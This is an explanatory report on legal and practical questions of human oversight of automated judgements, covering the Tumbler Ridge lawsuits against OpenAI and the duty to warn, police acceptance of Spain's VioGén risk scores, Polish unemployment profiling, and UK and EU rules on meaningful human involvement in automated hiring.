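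OpenAI also had options between silence and a police report. Lior suggests restricting a user's access or alerting an emergency contact, though alerting a contact is riskier than it sounds because a relative may be the person in danger. The company could have asked an outside threat assessment specialist to read the file. O'Leary says mental health and behavioural experts now review difficult cases. OpenAI could perhaps also have described the case to the RCMP without naming the user and asked whether they would want to know more.

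The ban was a fairly drastic intermediate step. It enforced the company's rules but alerted nobody who could check on Van Rootselaar or help her. It also didn't keep her off ChatGPT. Mother Jones reports that she kept using the second account to discuss violence until the attack.

This may be the easier part of the plaintiffs' case. Better detection of returning users would not have sent the police to anyone's home. It would reduce privacy somewhat, because the company has to recognise people who may be trying to hide who they are, but the company could have limited it to users it had banned for violence. A second account opened by someone whose first account had divided the safety team would also have been strong new evidence and a good reason to reconsider whether to report that person. O'Leary has since promised to improve this detection and to concentrate on the most dangerous offenders.

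### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

The discussion so far concerns breach, which a court may never consider, because the plaintiffs must also show that OpenAI owed the people of Tumbler Ridge a duty of care. American law doesn't normally require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's violence, but it makes exceptions for certain relationships. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976.

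Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. As Lior recounts, the doctors concluded that he should be confined, and they notified the campus police orally and in writing. The police found him rational, made him promise to stay away from her and let him go. He later killed her. Her parents sued, arguing that the doctors and the police should have warned the family or had Poddar confined.

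The court held that when a therapist determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect any reasonably identifiable victim. California wrote the principle into statute in 1985. Under the current version, therapists meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that only permit therapists to disclose a threat, and four that do neither.

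Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, relies on this principle. McIntyre reports that Stacey argued in an October 2026 filing that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar, and that OpenAI therefore had a similar responsibility. OpenAI replied that neither the company, nor Altman, nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law.

That reply is strong against a claim under the statute but weaker against an argument by analogy, because the court created the duty nine years before the statute existed and based it on the relationship between therapist and patient. Lior argues that the duty can extend beyond therapists to others who have special knowledge of a danger and some particular responsibility for the person who poses it, so her version of the analogy doesn't require ChatGPT to be a therapist. She considers the OpenAI case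 relatively straightforward in this respect because software flagged the conversations and people then read them.

There are still good reasons for a court to refuse. Even therapists, who have clinical training and spend hours with a patient, predict violence badly, and a reviewer at an AI company sees only text from someone they have never met. Lior also points out that Tarasoff's doctors knew who was in danger, whereas chatbot users often talk about violence without naming anyone. If Mother Jones is right, the place Van Rootselaar named was a mall, but she killed people elsewhere. Later courts have differed on whether the victim must be identifiable. A court that requires this would probably find that OpenAI owed these families no duty, while one that requires only that violence was foreseeable might let the case go on.

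The lack of an identifiable victim is a better argument against a duty to warn potential victims than against a duty to tell the police. OpenAI could not have warned the students in Tumbler Ridge, because nothing that has been made public from June 2025 pointed to them. But the police can visit a suspect without knowing who the victim might be.

Tarasoff's case also shows that a report may achieve nothing. The doctors warned the campus police, who spoke to Poddar and released him. The RCMP might have visited Van Rootselaar in the summer of 2025 and reached the same conclusion, and the province will have to show that this is unlikely. But the police would have had nearly eight months before the shooting, and local officers can find out things that a reviewer in California can't, such as whether there are guns in the house.

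A duty that applies only to companies that know about a threat could discourage them from looking for threats. Lior describes *Gavalas v. Google*, a lawsuit over the suicide of a man who had formed what the complaint calls a romantic relationship with Google's chatbot, Gemini. According to the complaint, the account drew 38 flags in five weeks and Google never restricted it. If courts held OpenAI liable because its employees had read the flagged conversations, and excused companies whose employees had not, the safest policy would be to leave flags unread. Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness. The wording in *Tarasoff* would support them, because it covers what a therapist should have determined as well as what the therapist did determine.

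A narrow duty therefore seems more defensible than a general one. It could require a company to have competent people read the most serious flags, and to tell the police when they conclude that a threat to life is credible, whether or not it is imminent. OpenAI would be liable under such a duty only if the plaintiffs can prove that its investigators reached that conclusion.

### The lawsuits up to December 2026

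In April 2026, families and injured survivors filed seven suits against OpenAI and Altman in federal court in California. Students, teachers and a principal who were at the school filed another thirty on 2 September. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). British Columbia sued later that month for negligence and for designing an unsafe product. It wants OpenAI to pay for the emergency response and the town's recovery, and the court to make the company change how it handles threats of violence. By November there were 41 suits, including one from the local school district.

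OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in Canada. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's police, schools, mental health treatment and gun laws. *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (MLex, 2026) adds that a California court cannot summon many of the witnesses there. The individual plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was based in California, and that British Columbia's rules could leave some families with very little compensation. The province also opposes sending the case to its courts. *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026) reports its argument that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United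 States.

Each side is pointing to the evidence it most wants a court to hear. Records in California would show who decided what in June 2025, and witnesses in British Columbia could say whether a call to the police would have changed anything. The choice of country may also affect the duty to warn, because *Tarasoff* is a California decision that Canadian courts do not have to follow.

On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits. It denied any duty to warn and argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with AI as it covers books and video games. That argument fits the claims about what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar better than the claims about the failure to report her, since a company's decision not to call the police isn't a conversation with a chatbot. In ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims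 are true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy. Even if the plaintiffs win at this stage, they will still have to prove that executives overruled the safety team.

British Columbia's part in the litigation became less certain in the same week. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) reports that, after her party lost the provincial election, departing attorney general Niki Sharma called on incoming premier Lorne Doerkson to confirm that his government would continue the suit. The province's independent privacy commissioner is separately investigating how ChatGPT used personal information in its exchanges with Van Rootselaar. In October OpenAI went to court to challenge the commissioner's order to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*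 (2026).

In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs sealed, allowing only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons. OpenAI had relied partly on British Columbia's privacy law, but she noted that nobody from the province had asserted a privacy interest and that its government opposed the sealing. By 5 December she had apparently not ruled on whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty, whether it was negligent or which country should hear the cases. Global News reports that the court will release the logs on 8 December. If they include chats from the banned account, the public will be able to read what OpenAI's reviewers read in June 2025, but only the company's internal records would show what the reviewers recommended and who rejected their recommendations.

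## Spanish police who rarely change a domestic-violence risk score

Police in Spain, like OpenAI's reviewers, have to judge from a conversation whether somebody will turn violent, and they do it thousands of times a month. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer fills in a questionnaire in a system called VioGén, and the software assigns her case a risk level. The officer may raise that level but reportedly leaves it unchanged about 95% of the time, which critics regard as rubber-stamping.

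VioGén started in 2007, and police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own tools. The protocol now in force, the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), reports more than 831,500 women and 7.1 million assessments up to January 2025. It also states that VioGén does not use machine learning. Officers are still in much the same position as somebody overseeing an AI system, because they have to accept or replace an output without being able to see how the software produced it.

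### From questionnaire to police protection

The officer completes the form after hearing the woman's account and, where possible, checking it with witnesses, relatives and documents. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (2025), a University of Valencia evaluation led by Martínez Garay, examines the version introduced in 2019. That version had 35 indicators, covering the history of violence, the man's characteristics, the woman's vulnerability, any children, and aggravating circumstances. The questions include whether the threats have got worse in the past six months and whether the woman has told the man that she wants to leave.

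The software gives each answer a weight, adds up the weights, and converts the total into a level of risk. The ministry keeps the weights secret. Since 2019 the software has also separately calculated the risk that the man might kill, using 13 of the 35 indicators. If that risk is high, the software raises a low result to medium or high without waiting for the officer.

There used to be five risk levels. The lowest was "not appreciated", which English-language reports usually translate as "negligible". The 2025 protocol abolished it, partly because some of the women assigned to it later suffered serious attacks. The police must take certain measures at each of the four remaining levels.

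| Level | Examples of required protection | Next assessment if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Phone or visit the woman, give safety advice, ask the man to hand in any licensed guns | Within 90 days, or 60 if court measures are in force |
| Medium | Interview her in person, patrol occasionally near her home, work and children's school | Within 30 days |
| High | Check the man's movements often and at random, ask prosecutors for an electronic tag | Within 7 days |
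| Extreme | Guard the woman permanently, monitor the man intensively | Within 72 hours |

Officers may raise the risk level when they notice signs of danger that the form doesn't capture, but may not lower it. Raising a case from low to medium commits their unit to patrols and monthly assessments. If the unit can't provide the required protection, officers must tell their superiors and record the problem. An overworked officer therefore has a reason, unrelated to the woman's danger, to leave a low score unchanged.

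### A figure from 2014

AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) and the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* both attribute the 95% figure to a 2014 study that neither names. Spanish officials gave The New York Times about the same figure in 2024 for *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*. They may have had a newer count or been repeating the old one. The ministry does not appear to have published an updated figure. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC in 2025 that researchers haven't systematically studied how the police use the tool.

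VioGén's risk protocol was replaced in 2016, according to *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), and new versions followed in 2019 and 2025. A new platform, VioGén-2, replaced the software in October 2024 (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure*, 2025). Some of these changes have probably given officers fewer occasions to change a score. The software now makes some of the increases itself, and the "not appreciated" level no longer exists, so officers can't raise a case from it to low. If officers still keep 95% of scores, that figure isn't quite comparable with the one from 2014.

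The 95% acceptance rate also leaves out much of what officers contribute. Two policewomen told Martínez Garay's team that almost every item on the form requires judgement, such as whether a man's jealousy is exaggerated. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger can answer "yes" to a doubtful item and get a higher score without manually changing the final risk level. Officers can also redo the form within 72 hours, before the final version goes to the court. The acceptance rate is therefore compatible with a lot of human influence or hardly any.

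### The case for calling it rubber-stamping

The ministry's user manual, the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), presents the assessment as an aid to a professional's decision. But Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of algorithms, concludes in *The External Audit of the VioGen System* (2022) that VioGén is in effect an automated system with minimal and inconsistent human oversight. The audit reports that officers raise the score in 5% of cases, and less often when they feel overworked.

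The effect of overwork is the more damaging of these findings. A woman is in no less danger because her officer is busy, so if officers change scores less often under pressure, they must be accepting some of them out of inertia. But Eticas's conclusions include no figures for this drop, and Eticas concedes that its sample of victims and lawyers was not representative.

One police union told the New York Times that some officers are responsible for more than 100 victims. The national average in 2022 was about 26 women per protection officer, according to ministry figures that Martínez Garay cites. Cases under police monitoring rose by 22.3% in 2024, to 101,962, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*.

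Critics rely most heavily on cases in which women were killed after a VioGén assessment. The New York Times reviewed a Spanish judicial agency's reports on 98 such women, all killed by partners or former partners. The software had scored 55 of them as negligible or low risk. One was Lobna Hemid, who reported in January 2022 that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. The software scored her risk as low, and police accepted the score. Her husband left custody the next day and killed her seven weeks later.

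The police seem to have done little to investigate Hemid's case. Neighbours who had heard her screams and staff at her children's school who had seen signs of trouble told the newspaper that the police never interviewed them. Hemid was tired and wanted to go home. An officer who checks so little can't know whether to accept the score.

Judges and forensic doctors could correct a bad score, but they don't always do so. Judges can ask forensic doctors for a fuller assessment, but Martínez Garay's team found only 117 assessments that used the VioGén form in the year to March 2022. Judges also decide on restraining orders. According to the New York Times, a judge refused one to Stefany González Escarraman in 2016, citing her negligible score and her husband's clean record. Her husband killed her about a month later. A judge in Málaga told the BBC that the score is only one of the things she considers,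 and that she sometimes grants orders to women with low scores.

Escarraman's family won a case against the state in 2020. It seems to be the case described in del Pozo Pérez (2023), in which Spain's National Court held the Interior Ministry responsible for the Civil Guard's poor protection of a woman. The algorithm had rated her risk "low", and the officers lowered this to "not appreciated" without making further inquiries. If this is the same case, the officers overrode the software and made the result worse, yet a count of overrides would include their change as an example of human judgement. The present rules forbid such a change because they allow officers only to raise the score.

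### Women killed after a low score

Most women who report violence get a low score, so many of those who are later killed will have had one even if the scores are informative. The fact that more than half of the 98 women had a negligible or low score therefore doesn't prove that officers should have changed many more scores.

In 2024, 83% of the 92,000 active cases were in the two lowest risk levels. If the scores were unrelated to killings, about 81 of the 98 women killed would have been in those levels, but only 55 were. On these figures, women scored medium or above were killed at nearly four times the rate of the rest, even though they received more protection.

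This calculation is rough because the killings appear in reports from 2010 to 2022, while the 83% is from 2024. Older data would make the difference larger, since the share of active cases in the lowest two levels was 94% in 2015 and 87% in 2021 in Martínez Garay's tables. The ministry also objects to counting the scores of those killed, because some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and in others the killer was a different partner.

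Killings are also too rare to show how often officers were right to accept a score. By the ministry's count, about 0.03% of the 814,000 women in the system were later killed. An officer could approve low scores unread for an entire career without any of those women being killed. Martínez Garay criticizes the ministry's secrecy but urges caution here, because any method of predicting such rare events will produce very many false alarms.

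Repeat violence is a better measure because it is much more common. According to the ministry, about 8% of women rated negligible risk and 14% of those rated low risk reported being harmed again. A low score therefore never meant that a woman was safe, and the 2025 protocol now describes the low level as the risk of an average victim. When a woman is harmed after an officer accepted her score, accepting it was a mistake only if the officer knew, or could easily have found out, something that set her apart from other women with the same score.

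Even these percentages depend on women going back to the police. In a ministry sample of about 32,500 cases, 18% of the women born in Spain and 9% of those born abroad were recorded as victims again within a year. Officials concluded from this that foreign-born women face less risk after a first report. But relative to population, foreign-born women who had already reported violence were killed about five times as often between 2015 and 2021. Martínez Garay suspects that many of them don't report a second time because they fear being deported or their partner losing his residence permit. If she is right, a formula tested against new reports will underestimate their risk, and an officer who hears a woman say she is afraid of being deported would then have a good reason to raise her score.

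### Five changes in every hundred

Suppose 100 women receive a low score, 14 of them will be harmed again, and officers raise five of the scores. At best, all five will belong to women who will be harmed again, or 36% of the 14. If officers choose at random, an average of 0.7 will. The table also shows the result for officers with a moderate ability to tell which women will be harmed again (a d′ of 1).

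| How officers choose | Scores raised | Women reached, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 5 | 5 |
| With a d′ of 1 | 5 | 2.6 |
| At random | 5 | 0.7 |
| With a d′ of 1 and a lower threshold | 21 | 7 |

The calculation assumes that officers raise low scores as often as others, although the 95% figure may cover every risk level. It also assumes that 14 in 100 women scored low would be harmed if officers changed no scores. If the ministry counted only women whose scores stayed low after officers had raised others, the group excludes some of the women in most danger, and the officers did better than the table suggests. Finally, the calculation treats every new report as a harm that the officer might have foreseen.

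Police can also reach a woman without protecting her from further violence. The best evidence that police protection works comes from a 2019 study by ministry researchers, which Martínez Garay describes. Among women who had police protection, 13.6% suffered repeat violence, compared with 38.7% of 194 women who had been scored as at some risk but whose cases the police had closed. However, the researchers could identify those 194 only because a new complaint had reopened their cases, so these women were probably in more danger to begin with. Protection very likely helps, but by less than the 25-percentage-point difference between the two groups.

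To reach half of the women, as in the last row of the table, officers with the same moderate ability would have to raise 21 scores instead of five, and 14 of the 21 would belong to women who were not going to be harmed again. Across the roughly 76,000 women who had negligible or low scores in 2024, that would move about 12,000 more into the medium level, when only about 16,000 were at medium or above. Without more staff, the police would have to take patrols away from women with higher scores, so it would be reckless to tell officers to override more often without knowing how well they choose which scores to raise.

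### Do professionals improve on the score?

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether police officers' changes make VioGén's risk scores more accurate. Research on similar tools elsewhere is mostly discouraging. *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders* (Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, 2009) found three studies that compared statistical scores before and after professionals adjusted them. In all three, the adjusted scores predicted reoffending less well.

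The closest parallel to VioGén may be the American federal probation service, where officers who change a risk level also almost always raise it. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) found that people whose level had been raised went on to reoffend at about the rate their original level predicted, so the changes had mostly increased supervision without improving the predictions.

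But an average can hide large differences between people. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) looked at American judges who overrode an algorithm's advice on bail. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant facts the algorithm lacked, and were less likely to overreact to striking events.

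People can also be good at noticing when a score is wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied an American child-abuse hotline where a technical fault made the software display some incorrect risk scores. Call screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was incorrect, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

Bail hearings and abuse hotlines differ from a Spanish police station, but these studies suggest that an officer's judgement is most likely to help when it adds information missing from the form. If a man has threatened his wife with a knife and the form already counts weapons, an officer who raises the score because of the knife is counting it twice. But if the woman was too frightened to answer half the questions, the score is based on incomplete information, and the officer who watched her struggle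 has evidence that the formula didn't include. A woman called Luz told the New York Times that she was repeatedly scored as low risk because fear and shame kept her from telling the police everything. After she got help from a specialist lawyer, her level rose to extreme. The ministry's rule that officers should act on signs missing from the form is therefore sensible, but it is unclear whether they have the time and training to look for them.

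### Clerks and job seekers in Poland

Polish job centres had a much lower override rate than the Spanish police. From 2014, Poland used a computer score based on 24 questions to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what kinds of help they could get. Those in the third profile, whom the system treated as furthest from finding work, could get very little help. The clerk who conducted the interview could change the result.

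Clerks changed the computer-generated profile of an unemployed person in 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), a report for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The explanations for the low rate included a lack of time, fear of trouble with superiors, and a belief that the computer was objective. None of these reasons concerns whether the profile suited the person.

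These reasons, more than the lower rate, make the Polish evidence for rubber-stamping stronger than the Spanish evidence. A rate of 0.58% could have been right if nearly all the profiles were correct. But a clerk who leaves a doubtful profile alone to avoid trouble with a manager isn't exercising judgement, and the manager shares the blame. The clerks also had less excuse than the police for letting errors stand, since moving a job seeker to a better profile doesn't require extra patrols. Poland ended the profiling in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal objected to the legal basis for collecting the data.

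### What an independent audit would need to record

The EDPS recommends that an organisation presume its decisions are automated when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and arrange its oversight accordingly. This presumption doesn't settle whether the law would treat the decisions as automated. Under it, the Interior Ministry would have to show that its officers add something to the system's recommendations, and it hasn't released the data needed to check this.

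Martínez Garay's team asked the ministry for data and received a sample with no information on repeat violence. A second sample used a type of follow-up form as a stand-in for repeat violence. Officers also complete that form for other reasons, and the ministry estimates that counting these forms gives roughly double the true rate. In one file, the woman's or man's country was missing in more than 70% of cases. Eticas says in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* that it had offered the ministry a free and confidential audit. It had to rely on interviews and public records instead. Juan José López-Ossorio, who heads the ministry's research on gender violence, then dismissed its findings on the grounds that Eticas had no access to VioGén's data.

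For each assessment, an auditor would need:

- the level that the software gave, the level that the officer recorded, and any answers that the officer altered in between
- the number of questions answered "don't know" and the sources that the officer consulted
- the officer's reason for raising the level or keeping it, which Eticas also recommends recording
- the officer's training, caseload and time spent on the case
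- the protection that the woman actually received
- any later violence by the same man, including violence that she told a doctor or social worker about but not the police

Data on caseload and time would show whether officers change the score less often when they are busy. Judging whether their changes are right is harder, because a woman whose risk level an officer raises also gets more protection, such as patrols. If nobody harms her, the officer may have been wrong about the danger, or the protection may have worked.

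Specialists could reassess a random sample of low-risk cases without seeing the score or the outcome. If 14% of the women in these cases are harmed again, a sample of 500 would include about 70 of them, enough to show whether a careful reader could have identified many of them. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, suggests that people state their own decision before they see the machine's. If officers did this for even a few thousand cases, an auditor could calculate their d′ directly and compare it with the formula's. There would also be a dated record of each officer's first opinion, as there is when a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's answer.

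López-Ossorio told the BBC that an outside audit could endanger the women in the system and compromise its procedures. That is a good reason not to publish case files, but auditors could work on anonymised records inside the ministry. Catalonia already publishes anonymised data from RisCanvi, the tool its prisons use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and Martínez Garay's team found that researchers could use the data without compromising anyone's privacy.

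## Hiring managers who reject applicants by score, and the legal test for human involvement

Employers who use software to score job applicants usually describe the score as advice, much as the Spanish ministry describes its risk levels. On this view, a hiring manager makes the decision, so it isn't automated. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looked at how more than 30 employers use such tools and published a report on 31 March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most of the employers thought their managers were meaningfully involved, but the ICO concluded in *Meaningful human involvement*, a section of its report, that in practice the employers were using the tools to make decisions automatically.

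Official figures probably understate how common automated decisions are, if the ICO is right about recruitment. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (ICO, 2026) reports that only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported making such decisions in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that people are still involved to some degree. Its own findings on recruitment are a good reason to doubt that inference.

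### Green, amber and red applicants

The ICO gives the example of a tool that asks applicants questions and marks each person green, amber or red. The hiring manager can see every score and answer, and has been trained to review them all, but concentrates on the green applicants, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as rubber-stamped and therefore solely automated, even though a person clicked to reject each applicant.

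The manager's click makes no difference because it only passes on the software's result. An automatic rule rejecting every red applicant would turn away the same people. The manager could have rescued one of them only after noticing something good in the answers, which is unlikely at a glance. The same manager makes genuinely human decisions about the green applicants, because he or she reads and weighs their answers. So two people who apply for the same job on the same day can have different legal rights, depending on whether the software rated them red or green.

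An average intervention rate would hide this. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people apply, and the software recommends interviewing the applicants it rates green and rejecting everyone else.

| Score | Applicants | Applications the manager read | Recommendations the manager changed | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 200 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Amber | 200 | 80 | 20 | 10% |
| Red | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
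| All | 1,000 | 280 | 80 | 8% |

The manager's overall override rate of 8% is higher than the 5% or so reported for the Spanish police, but all of the overrides were for green and amber applicants. The manager changed none of the outcomes for the 600 red applicants, who are most of the people rejected.

The evidence of inertia is that no applications were read. The zero in the red row doesn't prove inertia by itself, because the red applicants might all have lacked a qualification that the job requires.

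### Is glancing at the red applicants unreasonable?

An employer could fairly say that recruiters have always skimmed most applications. Reading 600 applications for five minutes each takes 50 hours. If few red applicants are any good and there are plenty of green ones, the employer gains almost nothing from those hours, so glancing at the red applications is sensible under the cost rule.

That calculation counts only the employer's losses. An employer who misses a good applicant hires another who is nearly as good, but the rejected applicant loses a job, and may lose several if other employers use the same software. As with the barge owner and the cargo, much of the harm falls on someone other than the party who would have to do the checking. A scoring tool also repeats the same mistake with everyone who resembles a given applicant, whereas recruiters who skim make different mistakes from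 one another.

UK law doesn't require the employer to spend the 50 hours, though. An employer may let software reject people, as long as the employer admits this and gives them certain protections.

### The test in Article 22A

The UK GDPR is the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 22A to it, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". According to the ICO, involvement is meaningful when a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Applying the software's result without properly considering whether it was appropriate doesn't count.

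The manager in the ICO's example seems to fit both descriptions. Nothing suggests that the manager lacked the power to override a red rating, and the employer had supplied both the answers and the training. Since the ICO still calls the rejections automated, the power to intervene can't be enough, and somebody has to consider the case. The test therefore comes close to the distinction between deliberate non-action and inertia. A manager who reads every red application and rejects them all is meaningfully involved, although the log would contain the same 600 rejections.

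Psychologists and managers often help choose what a tool measures and how much each trait matters, but this doesn't count as human involvement in a decision. The ICO points out that they do it long before anyone applies, so they can't change the result for a particular person. Occasional spot checks aren't enough either, according to Slaughter and May, a law firm that summarised the ICO's draft guidance. The draft also requires the reviewer to understand the system's logic, limits and risks.

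These rules don't cover every automatic filter. Slaughter and May report that, under the draft, software that applies a rule a person has already set doesn't make a decision in the relevant sense, while software that evaluates somebody does. A filter that removes applicants without a driving licence from a list of would-be drivers is therefore probably exempt, but a score for "resourcefulness" is not, because it evaluates the applicant.

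An employer whose managers aren't meaningfully involved has not broken the law merely by automating the decision. The ICO describes the 2025 Act as replacing a prohibition that had exceptions with "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Stricter rules apply where the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Otherwise, under Article 22C, an employer that makes significant decisions automatically must:

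- tell applicants about the decisions
- let them put their side of the case
- let them have a person review the result
- let them contest it

Employers who wrongly believe they use "decision support" will probably do none of this, and their rejected applicants won't know they can ask for a review.

The ICO leaves employers to choose between these safeguards and real human involvement in every decision. For the 600 red applicants, real involvement would take about 50 hours. If the employer automates the rejections instead and 4% of the applicants ask for a review, the reviews would take two hours. Safeguards that depend on complaints take little time largely because most people don't complain. If 30 of the 600 were good enough to interview, and they were no more likely than the others to ask for a review, the reviews would find about one of them.

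Most of the Act's data protection reforms have been in force since 5 February 2026, but the guidance on them is unfinished. The ICO (2026) consulted on its draft from 31 March to 29 May. It then indicated that a final version would follow in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, but none appears to have been published by early December. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. In November, Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) described the code as still to come, and Mondaq doesn't expect it to take effect before 2027. Article 22A already binds employers, but the more detailed demands in the draft guidance could still change.

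### What the regulator tells auditors to check

The ICO's advice for auditors covers AI systems in general. In ICO's *Human review*, it recommends that an organisation:

- log each occasion when a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons
- give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time
- train them, and check that they have suitable qualifications
- make them independent enough to challenge decisions and influence senior managers
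- test a sample of decisions against error limits set in advance, and report the results to senior managers

A log of overrides would be blank for the red applicants. Further down the same page, the ICO more usefully recommends recording reviewers' decisions generally and what they considered in making them. An employer could also automatically record whether the manager opened each application and for how long. Time is imperfect evidence because a page can stay open unread, but a manager who rejected 600 people in ten minutes can't have read their answers.

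Authority is harder to check than caseload because managers may have it formally but not in practice. The EDPS observes that people may hesitate to override a system for fear of the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. A hiring manager who hires an applicant scored red takes a personal risk, because everyone can see the software's advice if the new employee does badly. If the manager follows the score and the employer loses a good applicant, nobody finds out. An auditor could therefore ask what happened to the last few managers who overrode a score and were wrong.

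The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation gives reviewers misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful. This resembles a seeded test, which an employer could run by planting a few strong applications with false red scores and counting how many the manager still advances. The manager in the example would reject them all.

A simpler check is to have another recruiter read a random 100 of the red applications without seeing the scores. At five minutes each, this takes a little over eight hours. If 5% of red applicants deserve an interview, the recruiter should find about five, and would have less than a 1% chance of finding none. Spot checks like this can show an employer how many good applicants it is rejecting, though they can't turn the original rejections into human decisions.

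### EU law and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU kept the rule that Britain relaxed. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* gives rejecting a job application as an example of a significant effect, and says that routinely approving a system's recommendations is unlikely to count as meaningful human intervention.

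The EU's Court of Justice widened the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

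The court was concerned that applicants could lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. A bank employee's signature could then take the refusal outside Article 22, and the agency that knew how the score worked would not have to explain it to the applicant. The same gap can arise in hiring when one company sells the scores and another rejects the applicants. If employers draw strongly on the scores, the company that produces them may also be making automated decisions, although this depends largely on whether it acts for itself, as SCHUFA did, or only on the employer's instructions.

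The SCHUFA test concerns how closely the outcome follows the score, while the ICO's test concerns what the reviewer did. The rejections of the red applicants fail both. A manager who reads 600 red applications and agrees with every score is clearly involved under the ICO's test, but it is less clear whether they "draw strongly" on the scores. The sensible answer is that they don't if they would have rejected the same people without them. Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, takes a similar position in a preventive warning, which carried no penalty, to a company that planned to rank CVs with AI. Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment* reports that the regulator expects the person deciding to assess the score critically and reach an independent conclusion that the tool hasn't determined in advance.

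Breaking Article 22 can lead to large fines. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch regulator announced a fine of €824,990,000 for Uber, according to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*. The regulator concluded that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had shut drivers out of their accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, without meaningful human involvement. Uber has appealed. The case is of little help with the red applicants, because a person did take part in rejecting them and the dispute is whether that person took part enough. Rulings on that question may soon follow, because on 11 November 2026 the EDPB, the board of European data protection regulators, chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its coordinated enforcement in 2027.

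### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

An employer can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person make the decision, but the AI Act still applies, because it classes most hiring software as high-risk even when a person formally decides. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including by disregarding or reversing an output. Article 26(2) requires deployers, such as employers, to assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

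Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. It criticises the Act for making providers responsible for raising awareness, even though the bias also depends on motivation and how the organisation arranges the work. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but it can't give the hiring manager 50 more hours to review applications.

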